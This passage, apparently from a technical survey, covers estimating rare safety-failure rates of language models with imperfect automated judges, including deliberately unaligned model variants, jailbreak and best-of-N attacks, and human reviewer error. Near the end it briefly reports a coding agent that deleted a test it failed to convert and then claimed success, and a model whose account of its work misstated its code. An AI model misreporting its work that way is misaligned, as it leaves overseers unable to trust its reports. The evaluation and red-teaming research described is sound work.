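The same problem affects very accurate classifiers at a large enough scale. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) revisits the example of a program that searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the program returns 9,900 of them and 10 million documents in other languages.

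Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the evaluator knows the false positive rate extremely precisely. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a limit by comparing the rate the judge reports with the rate it would report if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. The reported rate must be lower by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both the reported rate and the judge's error rates, which are estimated from human labels.

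If the failure limit is 1 in 10,000 and the judge has 85% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, the judge would flag outputs from a system at the limit only 0.0084 percentage points more often than outputs from a system that never fails. By Feng and colleagues' formula, even with unlimited free judging, people would have to label about 3.8 million acceptable outputs to give the perfect system an even chance of passing. Having people review 30,000 outputs directly would be far cheaper. The test is better suited to common failures, and one of the paper's main illustrations uses a limit of 25%.

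### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures easier to find by drawing outputs from an altered, less safe version of the system. The evaluator then corrects for the alteration by giving each output a weight:

estimate = average of [h(x) × p(x)/q(x)].

Here h(x) is 1 if output x is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original system's probability of producing x, and q(x) is the altered version's probability. For a language model, each probability is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in x, the short pieces of text that the model generates one at a time. The estimate is right on average if the altered version can produce every failure that the original can.

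Suppose a system fails on a certain prompt once in 10,000 outputs. An altered version fails half the time, and each failing output is 5,000 times as likely as in the original. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered version will fail. Counting each failure as 1/5,000 and dividing the total by 500 gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of about 4.5%. Direct sampling would need five million outputs to reach the same error.

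The method works less well if the alteration makes some failures much more likely than others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. For N samples,

squared relative error = [(1 − r)/r + D/r]/N,

where r is the share of the altered version's outputs that fail and D is the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by their squared mean. In the example, r is 0.5 and D is zero.

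Now suppose half of the original system's failures are of a second kind, which the altered version produces only once in 100,000 outputs, and each of these failures has a weight of 5. In 99.5% of runs, the 500 samples would include none of them. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, and the weights would be similar enough to make it look reliable. In the other 0.5%, a single such failure would make the estimate about 100 times too high.

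### How judging errors affect the weights

When a judge decides which outputs count as failures, importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original system's outputs. The judge's bias can make this rate differ from the true failure rate, and drawing more samples doesn't remove that bias.

A single false alarm can greatly inflate the estimate because acceptable outputs tend to have large weights. Suppose the altered version in the example gives ordinary refusals half as often as the original, so each has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 samples, that adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate and as much as 10,000 real failures would add. Missed failures do less damage. If they are unrelated to the weights, they lower the estimate on average by the fraction of failures the judge misses.

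Importance sampling can also make full human review affordable. Reviewing all 500 outputs for one prompt costs $2,500 and makes the judge's errors irrelevant, but doing this for 313 prompts would cost $782,500. An evaluator who can't afford that can review a random sample, using the earlier rule for choosing items. Each correction is now also multiplied by its output's weight w, so the best probability of review is proportional to w√u, where u is the judge's expected squared error.

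### Making the system less safe

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues create the altered version by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing requests, then partly removing it as the model writes. To keep the weights stable, they can blend the altered token probabilities with the original ones or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings on a tenth of the prompts and use them for the rest.

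Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, without using any jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they drew 10,000 random responses per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Importance sampling generally matched the rates from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they report estimating rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

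The evidence for accuracy at such low rates is limited. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 responses contains one failure on average, and contains no failures 37% of the time. The comparison left out requests with no failures in the reference sample, so the remaining reference rates tend to be higher than the true rates.

A fine-tuned model decided whether each response was harmful, counting any score of at least 0.75 out of 1 as a failure. GPT-OSS-120B scored the responses in separate tests of flattery and made-up facts. The same judge scored both the importance samples and the reference samples, so agreement between the two can't reveal the judge's mistakes. Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation.

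The failure rate for one prompt is also a poor predictor of the rate for similar prompts. When another model reworded the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator therefore needs estimates for many prompts from the stated distribution.

Yang and colleagues, writing in September, change the model's weights instead of its activations. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, repeats these steps:

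1. Draw outputs from the current altered model.
2. Adjust the model to raise a score associated with the failure, such as the probability of a target word.
3. Penalise changes to the original token probabilities, with a larger penalty if the importance weights become too uneven.

After training, the method estimates the failure rate from fresh outputs. It needs no initial examples of the failure, but the training score must cover every important kind. If the score misses one, the altered model may rarely produce it, as in the example with weights of 5.

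The researchers tested 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. In one group of tests, they aimed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs, the method required about 1,100 samples after training, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Even with training included, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for single-word events rarer than 10⁻⁷. However, it used about 60 times as much computing as direct sampling for one three-word sequence that occurred in 0.26% of outputs.

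Most of these events were the appearance of particular words, which a program can detect without error. A simple profanity classifier defined the rest, so its score was correct by definition. The results therefore show how well the method handles rare events, but not how well it would work with a safety judge that makes mistakes.

### Scoring estimates of rare events

The usual error measures can also make a bad estimator look good. With squared relative error, an estimate 100 times too high scores 9,801, while an estimate of zero scores only 1. Yang and colleagues instead measure how many factors of ten separate each estimate from the truth, so an estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong. They report the 95th percentile of this error across runs.

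Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July, let the evaluator set the relative cost of estimates that are too high or too low. For a true rate q and an estimate p, their loss is

∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, taken from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises overestimates relative to underestimates. When α is 0, the loss is ordinary squared error, which penalises a tenfold overestimate 100 times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. At 1.5 the penalties are about equal, and at 2 the penalty for the underestimate is almost five times as large. The loss is "proper", meaning that reporting something other than the best estimate can't improve the expected score.

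The choice of α changed which estimator performed better. The researchers estimated how often random inputs would make a given token the top choice of models with one, two or four layers. The true rates were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their own estimator splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps, just as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive one-in-ten events. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, it performed better than an older method called Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α at 2, the older method performed better because it tended to overestimate. Since missing a dangerous failure usually does more harm than a false alarm, a safety evaluator has reason to choose an α above 1.5.

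The event in these tests was the target token having the highest score, so no judge was involved. This kind of loss compares an estimate with a reference rate. If a judge supplies that rate, estimators can lower their loss by reproducing the judge's errors.

### Splitting partial outputs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failures without altering the model. The method starts many outputs with equal weights and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. Each group then gets about the same number of copies, which share the group's total weight. Rare beginnings that seem likely to lead to failure therefore get more continuations, each with a small weight. The final estimate is the total weight of the outputs that fail, and it is unbiased however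 the groups are chosen.

The grouping does affect the noise. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. Grouping by toxicity score alone made the method less efficient than direct sampling. Grouping by the model's internal activations early on and by toxicity score later made it about twice as efficient in the best case. For three such versions, the average of 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference rate, but this was partly luck. A single run of 14,336 samples had a typical error larger than the rate, and the reference sample of about a million outputs contained only 13 toxic stories.

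Llama 3.1 8B failed on 0.25% of StrongREJECT requests about illegal goods. With the same number of samples, the method's average estimate of this rate was 26% too high, compared with 129% for the April method.

In both tests, an output counted as a failure if a classifier's score passed a threshold. False alarms can again have large weights. Suppose ordinary outputs account for 99% of the probability but only a tenth of 14,336 samples. One false alarm among them would then add about 0.07 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, which is over 50 times the rate of toxic stories.

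Because the samples come from the original model, the evaluator can rescore them if the definition of failure changes. In another toxic-story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Versions of their method that used the model's activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate on average, while the April method's reused samples gave an estimate 58% too low. The evaluator can also rescore the samples with human verdicts instead of the classifier's, and reviewers can start with the flagged outputs that have the largest weights.

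## When a judge's errors change with the system or the attack

Several of the methods described so far rely on measuring a judge's sensitivity and false positive rate on one set of outputs and applying them to another. An evaluator might carry the rates over from one prompting style to another, from an old system to a new one, or from deliberately collected failures to those that arise on their own. This reduces the human labelling needed, but it works only if the rates stay the same. The MLCommons results give reason to doubt that they do, because the error rates measured on 859 labelled responses could not have held in the full run. Audits from 2026, which used labelled outputs from several conditions, show how much the rates can change.

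### The same judge with and without memory

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied office assistants that store past emails and retrieve them when answering new ones. Such an assistant may, for example, include one patient's records in a reply to another patient. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers had each assistant answer the same message with and without retrieved emails. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged whether each response was unsafe, and human annotators labeled 855 pairs of responses as the reference.

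| | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to human review | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) | 11.0 points |
| Flagged by the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) | 20.2 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 95% | 99% | |
| Judge's false positive rate | 4.5% | 16.5% | |

A judge's false alarms cancel out in a comparison if they are equally common on both sides. Here they were almost four times as common with memory as without it, so the judge estimated memory's effect at 20 points, while human reviewers found 11.

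Correcting the judge's results with error rates measured without memory would have made this worse. Suppose an evaluator measures the judge's sensitivity (95.2%) and false positive rate (4.5%) without memory, then uses them to correct the judge's reported failure rate of 33.6% with memory. The usual formula gives (33.6 − 4.5)/(95.2 − 4.5), or 32%. The estimated effect of memory rises to 22 points, twice the true figure.

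The change also differed between workplaces. The published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 1% to 29% in emails to a simulated university registrar and from about 9% to 17% in a simulated medical practice, but stayed near 1% in real emails from the energy company Enron. An evaluator who checked the judge only on the Enron emails would have missed both increases.

Across all the labels, the judge disagreed with the human annotations in 159 cases. In 78 of them, the judge had flagged routine office work. In 31, it cited information that the response did not contain, and in 26 it mistook sending a person their own data for a leak. Memory probably makes such mistakes more likely by showing the judge more personal details.

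The study's main finding is that violations become more common as an assistant's stored history grows. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors cannot have caused this trend, because none of the error types depends on the history's length. But the audit's tables compare memory with no memory, not short histories with long ones. If longer histories bring more personal details into the responses, false alarms could also increase.

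Other results in the paper support the trend better. The trend also appeared in the Enron emails, where the judge made few mistakes. A separate test of agents that use software tools involved no judge, because a program checked whether the agents had exposed planted passwords and keys. In that test, violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform.

### When nearly all errors are false alarms

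A judge may need correction even when nearly all its mistakes go in one direction. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for models that accept spoken requests, using a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B as the judge. Annotators labelled 500 responses from five models without knowing the model, the defence or the judge's verdict. They disagreed with the judge on 46 responses, 43 of which were false alarms. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless text on the same topic, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous.

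Lin and colleagues conclude that their reported failure rates are upper bounds, and that the defence probably works better than the judge's scores suggest. The labelled sample supports the first conclusion, since the judge flagged 45% of its responses as unsafe and people flagged 37%.

The second conclusion holds only if the judge has the same error rates with and without the defence. At the rates in the sample, the measured improvement would then be about 85% of the true improvement. But a defence changes how a model refuses, and the style of refusal caused the false alarms.

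Suppose the defence reduces the true failure rate from 50% to 10%. With a constant false positive rate of 13.7%, the judge would report an improvement of 34 points instead of 40. If the defended model gave shorter refusals, and this lowered the false positive rate from 20% to 5%, the judge would report 45 points. The published error counts combine responses with and without the defence, so they can't show which case applies.

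### Judges on the outputs of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examined how judges perform when the tested systems are under attack. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test set, to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, ranging from repeating the plain request to automatically searching for wording that weakens refusals. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs on a five-point scale. An output counted as harmful if it at least partly complied with the request, even if its information was wrong.

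The researchers compared four judges' verdicts with these labels on 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and many results were close to that. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't solve the problem. For one judge, the chance of scoring a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

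The false alarms changed which attacks looked effective. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful. One attack, best-of-N, generates many outputs and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate after correction.

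On several of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Averaging their scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings.

The title overstates what these results show about judges in ordinary use, because people labelled only outputs that another judge, the one from StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This saved money, since most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal. But it also removed the cases that are easiest to judge and kept every false alarm that the four judges share with the StrongREJECT judge.

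Suppose a test produces 10,000 outputs, and the first judge correctly passes 9,000 of them. Of the 1,000 it flags, 220 are harmful. A second judge also passes the easy 9,000 but guesses at random on the rest. It would score 50% on a balanced sample of the flagged outputs, yet agree with human review on 95% of all outputs. The failure rate based on its labels would be 5%, when the true rate is 2.2%. Its squared correlation with human labels would be only about 0.10, so using it would save roughly 4% if it cost a hundredth as much as human review.

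The audit also can't show how many failures the StrongREJECT judge missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it passed. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms without adding missed failures, so it can only lower a success rate. It can also lower the rate too far, because precision applies to single outputs, while an attack counts as successful on a request if any of its outputs is harmful. A request with several flagged outputs is more likely to include a real failure than a request with only one.

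The paper's summary of its labels appears to swap two percentages, giving 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts fit the paper's statement that labels became rarer as the harm rating rose. About 78% of the StrongREJECT judge's flags were therefore false alarms.

### Newer judges

All four judges in the audit date from 2024, and some later ones do much better. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with two human annotators on 82.3% and 81.2% of 288 outputs, half of them harmful, while the annotators agreed with each other on 76.0%. The outputs all came from one study, so this does not show whether the judge would do as well on other attacks.

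Newer judges still differ widely when they score the same outputs. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges identical instructions and 900 responses from each of two models. The table shows the share of responses that five of the judges classified as complying with a harmful request. The last row gives estimates from human labels on 99 and 89 of the responses.

| Judge | Responses from Qwen2.5 7B | Responses from Gemma 3 12B |
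|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| Human review | 27.1% | 28.2% |

These judges seem to miss failures rather than flag too many, so multiplying their results by precision would move them further from the human figures. The human estimates have typical errors of about 6 and 8 points, but there is still little doubt that the smallest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, misses failures. It found no harmful compliance in the Gemma responses, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of them because most were clear refusals.

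The small judges' sensitivity also depended on the attack. They often classified a harmful answer as evasive if it was presented as fiction or history. With Gemini's verdicts as the reference, gpt-oss-20b detected all 26 complying Qwen responses with a fictional framing, while Llama 3.1 8B detected none. Qwen3 8B detected 8 of 10 harmful answers to a more direct attack but only 53 of 152 overall. An evaluator who measured Qwen3 8B's sensitivity only on direct attacks would greatly overestimate it for the others.

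*MultiBreak* (2026) found similar differences in multi-turn conversations. Two recent safety judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, differed by about 30% in the attack success they reported for the same two models.

A judge's agreement with people can also be lowest on the least safe systems. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared a judge with human checks on 12 models, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa fell as attack success rose (correlation −0.96) and was lowest for a very small model that often wrote incoherent replies. The judge's confidence was only weakly related to kappa, so it was a poor guide to where agreement was low. The study had about 80 checked replies per model, and the less safe models also tended to be small, so it can't separate the effect of attack success from that of model size.

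A judge's errors can change when the safety standard or the language of the requests changes, even if the system stays the same. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the instructions redefined what counted as unsafe, the judges mostly kept applying their own standard. They responded better to new facts, and explaining recent slang and events in the prompt raised their average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.06, or about 10%. An evaluator with an unusual safety policy therefore needs human labels made under that policy, because published accuracy figures are measured against a different standard.

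Bin Safi suggests first counting how often a judge uses each category, which requires no human labels. A judge that calls 180 responses evasive and none compliant deserves a closer look. With several judges, an evaluator can flag any judge that uses a category at most a third as often as another judge does, provided the category makes up at least 10% of the other judge's verdicts. The check can't be used when failures are rare, and it won't catch a judge that flags the right number of responses but the wrong ones.

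### Picking the output with the highest score

Under a best-of-N attack, a judge's errors can grow even if its false positive rate stays fixed. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of outputs, and the judge has the running example's sensitivity of 85% and false positive rate of 5%. An evaluator generates N outputs for each request and counts the request as a successful attack if the judge flags any of them. If the judge's errors are independent, the results are as follows.

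| Outputs per request | Requests with a real failure | Requests with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 41% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |

With 100 outputs per request, the judge marks nearly every attack as successful, when only a tenth were. An attack that samples more outputs looks stronger even if it has no effect on the system. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers runs of up to 10,000 trials per request. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), almost all of a judge's reported successes on the 20 hardest prompts were false, although false alarms made up only about 1.4% of the outputs there. At that rate, 50 harmless outputs have an even chance of producing at least one flag.

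The same problem affects numerical scores. Suppose a judge's score is an output's true harmfulness plus an error, and the two vary independently and follow normal distributions with variances τ² and σ². On average, the share of the top score's lead over the mean that comes from error is

σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The lead grows with N, averaging about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of 10 outputs, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. If the two variances are equal, half of the lead is error at any N, so the absolute error in the winning score more than doubles between 10 and 1,000 outputs.

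Some attacks use the judge's score to search for better wording, which can steer the search towards outputs that the judge scores incorrectly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear increase in human-rated harm as attacks progressed. But people labelled only flagged outputs, so this result describes how harmful those outputs were, not whether the attacks produced more of them.

When evaluators search many conditions for the worst one, the condition with the highest reported failure rate may be the one where the judge raises the most false alarms. This is another reason to check that condition with fresh human labels.

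### Collecting several flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If a share r of flags are real and each flag is right or wrong independently, the chance that at least one of k flags is real is

1 − (1 − r)^k.

At the audit's precision of 22%, one flag has a 22% chance of being a real failure, five flags have a 71% chance of including at least one, and 13 flags have a 96% chance. The extra outputs and judge scores cost little.

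The assumption of independence is doubtful because the audit found that the judges' accuracy varied widely between requests. In the extreme case, all flags would be real for 22% of requests and false for the other 78%. The average precision would be the same, but a thirteenth flag would add no information beyond the first.

Human review of the flagged outputs avoids this assumption. At $5 per output, reading up to 13 outputs for each of 100 requests would cost at most $6,500, and reviewers could move on to the next request once they found a real failure. This would confirm which flagged attacks worked, but it wouldn't find failures the judge missed.

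The audit also provides a set of 41 requests that are easier to judge, on which the judges' average accuracy rises to 70%. Using only these requests would exclude the kinds of harm that are hardest to judge, so the evaluator would measure a different failure rate.

### Fresh paired labels for each system and condition

The most dependable remedy is to draw a new random paired sample for every combination of system and condition in which the judge's error rates might differ. Prediction-powered inference can then correct for the judge's errors separately in each combination, as long as the human labels are right.

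The judge in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' memory audit would still be useful in this design, even though its uncorrected scores nearly doubled the apparent effect of memory. The published counts imply that its squared correlation with human labels was 0.62 without memory and 0.50 with it. If judging were free, each human label would be worth about 2.7 labels without a judge in the no-memory condition and 2.0 in the memory condition, enough to halve the cost of human review.

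Labeling becomes expensive when a test has many conditions. Detecting a change in the false positive rate as large as the one in the memory audit takes about 100 acceptable outputs from each condition. Some sampled outputs will be failures, so the two conditions need about 240 labels, or $1,200 at the running example's price. Testing ten systems under five attacks creates 50 conditions, and labeling them would cost about $28,000 even if only a tenth of outputs failed.

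*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* recommends that humans check at least 10% of replies, spread across models and levels of judge confidence. Because precision depends on the number of labels, a fixed percentage can give too few for a short test and more than needed for a long one. With 400 replies per model, a 10% check gives 40 labels, and an estimate of a 5% false positive rate would have a typical error of more than 3 percentage points.

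An evaluator who can't afford human labels for every condition can start by labelling the conditions most likely to change the judge's errors. These include attacks that alter the style of the output, defences that alter how the system refuses, and features such as memory that give the judge new material to read. For conditions with no labels, the evaluator should report a wider range of possible failure rates rather than apply the correction from another condition.

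### Estimates that use bounds on the error rates

One way to obtain that range is to assume only that the judge's error rates lie within certain limits. Suppose earlier audits found false positive rates from 4.5% to 16.5% and sensitivities from 95% to 99%. If the judge flags 33.6% of outputs in a new condition, the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 21% and 32%. This method requires no new human labels. As with the bias bound ζ in comparisons between systems, more judge scores can't narrow the range, and the range is valid only if the new error rates fall within the assumed limits.

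Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, first released in April, combine such limits with a small paired sample. Their method finds the failure rate θ, sensitivity s and false positive rate f that best explain all the scores. It does this by maximising

n₁₁ log(θs) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − s)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + m₁ log(q) + m₀ log(1 − q).

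The n terms count paired outputs. The first subscript is 1 if people found a failure, and the second is 1 if the judge flagged the output. The m terms count outputs that only the judge scored, with m₁ flagged and m₀ passed. The expected share of outputs that the judge flags is q = sθ + f(1 − θ). The limits on s and f keep the estimated error rates plausible when there are few human labels.

By default, Shen and colleagues set these limits to the ranges that contain s and f with 75% probability, estimated from the paired sample. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which is equivalent to adding roughly 10% more human labels. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

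The method assumes that the paired outputs and the judge-only outputs come from the same system, so it makes better use of fresh labels but doesn't replace them. Limits taken from an old system can introduce a bias that more data won't remove. When judge scores are plentiful and s and f are fixed at slightly wrong values, the formula in the paper implies a bias of about

−[(1 − θ) × (error in f) + θ × (error in s)]/(s − f).

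In the running example, assuming a false positive rate of 4% instead of 5% raises the estimated failure rate by 1.1 points, while assuming a sensitivity of 84% instead of 85% raises it by only 0.1 points. If the true failure rate were 1%, the same mistake in the false positive rate would add 1.2 points and more than double the estimate. When failures are rare, an evaluator should therefore put most of the effort into estimating the false positive rate accurately.

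### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, released in March, propose a method that needs no human labels. It measures how much a judge's scores change when the evaluator alters something that shouldn't matter, such as the formatting of a response. It then adjusts the scores to limit the effect of such changes:

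1. Score the whole batch of outputs.
2. Alter one response at random, score the batch again and record how far the scores moved. Repeat this many times and calculate the typical movement, Δ, as a root mean square.
3. Choose a limit τ on the movement and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it, and check that Δ × √(2/δ) is less than τ.
4. If it isn't, shrink all scores towards a central value until it is.
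5. Add random noise, up to a maximum that the formula sets.

The adjusted scores for the original batch and a randomly altered one then differ by more than τ with probability at most δ. With δ at 1%, the typical movement has to be less than about a fourteenth of τ, so the scores of a judge that is sensitive to formatting have to be shrunk a lot. The guarantee holds for any amount of noise up to the maximum, however small, so it depends more on the shrinking than on the noise.

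The researchers tested four judges on 500 difficult user queries, with τ at 0.5 and δ at 1%. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. Because those rankings came from the same judges, a high correlation shows that the method preserved the judges' rankings but doesn't show whether they matched people's.

The method requires extra judge scores, and its guarantee covers only the batch and the kinds of alteration tested, along with any unknown influences whose effect is no larger than that of those alterations. Feuer and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover absolute accuracy. The method can help an evaluator find a judge that reacts too strongly to layout or wording, but it can't correct a failure rate. If a judge mistakes a refusal followed by safety advice for harmful compliance in every format, its scores won't change and the error will remain.

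## When human review is not a reliable reference

Every correction described so far moves the judge's estimate towards the rate that reviewers would report if they read every output. Shen and colleagues, for example, define the true label as the verdict of an "oracle", such as a human expert. If the reviewers' verdicts are biased, the corrected estimate has the same bias.

Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, and its reviewers catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable outputs. On average they report

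0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9%.

About two-thirds of the outputs the reviewers flag are acceptable. After only 79 labels, this bias is a larger source of error than sampling, and further labels only narrow the interval around the biased estimate of 2.9%. As with an automated judge, the bias depends on the system's failure rate. The same reviewers would report 10.8% for a system that fails 10% of the time.

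Even a perfect judge would not help. Its estimate of 1% would be correct, but it would appear to miss 69% of failures in the paired sample, so prediction-powered inference would raise the estimate to 2.9%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses a judge's two error rates to recover the true rate, also works for human reviewers. But the evaluator has to know the reviewers' error rates, and measuring them requires a better reference. If the evaluator assumed a false positive rate of 1% when it was really 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.1%, still about twice the true figure.

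### How often reviewers disagree

If each output has one right verdict and two reviewers disagree on a fraction d of outputs, their average error rate is at least d/2. It can be much higher, because the reviewers can also agree on a wrong verdict.

The two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* disagreed on 7.4% of responses, so they were wrong on at least 3.7% on average. The failure rate was 15.5% according to the automated judge, 15.3% according to the first annotator and 9.8% according to the second. The judge agreed with the first annotator on 95.4% of responses, more often than the two annotators agreed with each other. An evaluator who hired only the first annotator would have rated the judge more highly than one who hired only the second.

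Reviewers disagreed much more in *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people. They gave conflicting verdicts on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) averaged only 0.31. Of the undisputed pairs, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth person settled the disputes and called 57 of the 143 harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. Leaving out disputed pairs, a common shortcut, would therefore have understated the harm. The overall rate would have ranged from 13% if every disputed pair were counted as safe to 40% if every one were counted as harmful.

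Some high disagreement figures come from samples chosen to be difficult. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts that a strong classifier had apparently got wrong in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers. They changed the harmful-or-safe label on 27.5% of these prompts, but that figure is a poor guide to the rest of the dataset. The new labels seemed to be better, since replacing the old ones with them raised a classifier's average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811.

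Human raters can also agree well with each other. The 17 people who rated every response in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) on a five-point harm scale reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Sources of reviewer error

Reviewers sometimes disagree about the standard rather than the output. The *DisaBench* annotators ranked categories of prompts almost identically by harmfulness, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. They mainly differed over how severe the harm was, and a clearer scale might have fixed that.

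Other standards allow more than one defensible answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, whose model judges disagreed about the safety of regulated advice, also had the models classify the requests themselves as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The share classified as safe ranged from 13% to 81% across models for requests about automated decisions and regulated advice, but was below 10% for every model for requests about violence and similar harms. Requests in the first group have no single true failure rate until the evaluator decides what the standard requires for them. The evaluator can write a rule for each recurring dispute, or report the failure rate under each reading of the standard.

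Reviewers may also lack relevant knowledge. Each *DisaBench* annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own disability, so a panel without that experience might rate the same material as less harmful. Hiring more non-experts may not make up for this. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a paper on labelling images, cites earlier work on pathology images in which labels pooled from non-pathologists stopped improving after about six people per image area.

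Reviewer fatigue can create a false difference between systems. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of failures in the morning and 75% in the afternoon, and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs all day. If two systems both fail 10% of the time, the one reviewed in the morning will appear to fail 11.3% of the time and the other 9.3%. Shuffling the two systems' outputs together removes this difference, and including outputs with known verdicts throughout the day shows whether the reviewer's accuracy is falling.

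Long agent transcripts are also difficult to review because the agent's own account of its work can be false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to update a set of software tests. It deleted one it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests had been converted. A reviewer who read only the closing summary would have passed this session.

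peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a similar mistake made during a review. Automated graders had marked some runs by Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. On skimming them, peralice suspected bugs in the graders, because the model's description of its work seemed honest. A closer reading showed that the description gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, which changed what the solution was doing. If that first impression had served as the reference label, the graders' correct verdicts would have counted as false alarms.

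### When a model is the better reviewer

An automated judge may apply a written standard more consistently than typical reviewers. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) on 392 HarmBench conversations. The models all used the same detailed definitions of harm. In 30.1% of conversations, the people did not all agree on whether the conversation showed intent to commit a non-violent crime, compared with 8.4% for the models. For harassment, the rates were much closer, at 4.3% and 3.8%.

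The models can be consistent and still wrong, because they can share mistakes. Stronger evidence comes from the 91 conversations in which the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models about intent, which revealed two systematic kinds of annotator error. Better training would probably reduce one of them, but the definitions change often, and retraining every annotator after each revision would cost too much, whereas a model can just be given the new definitions.

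Models still disagree with one another on other material. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

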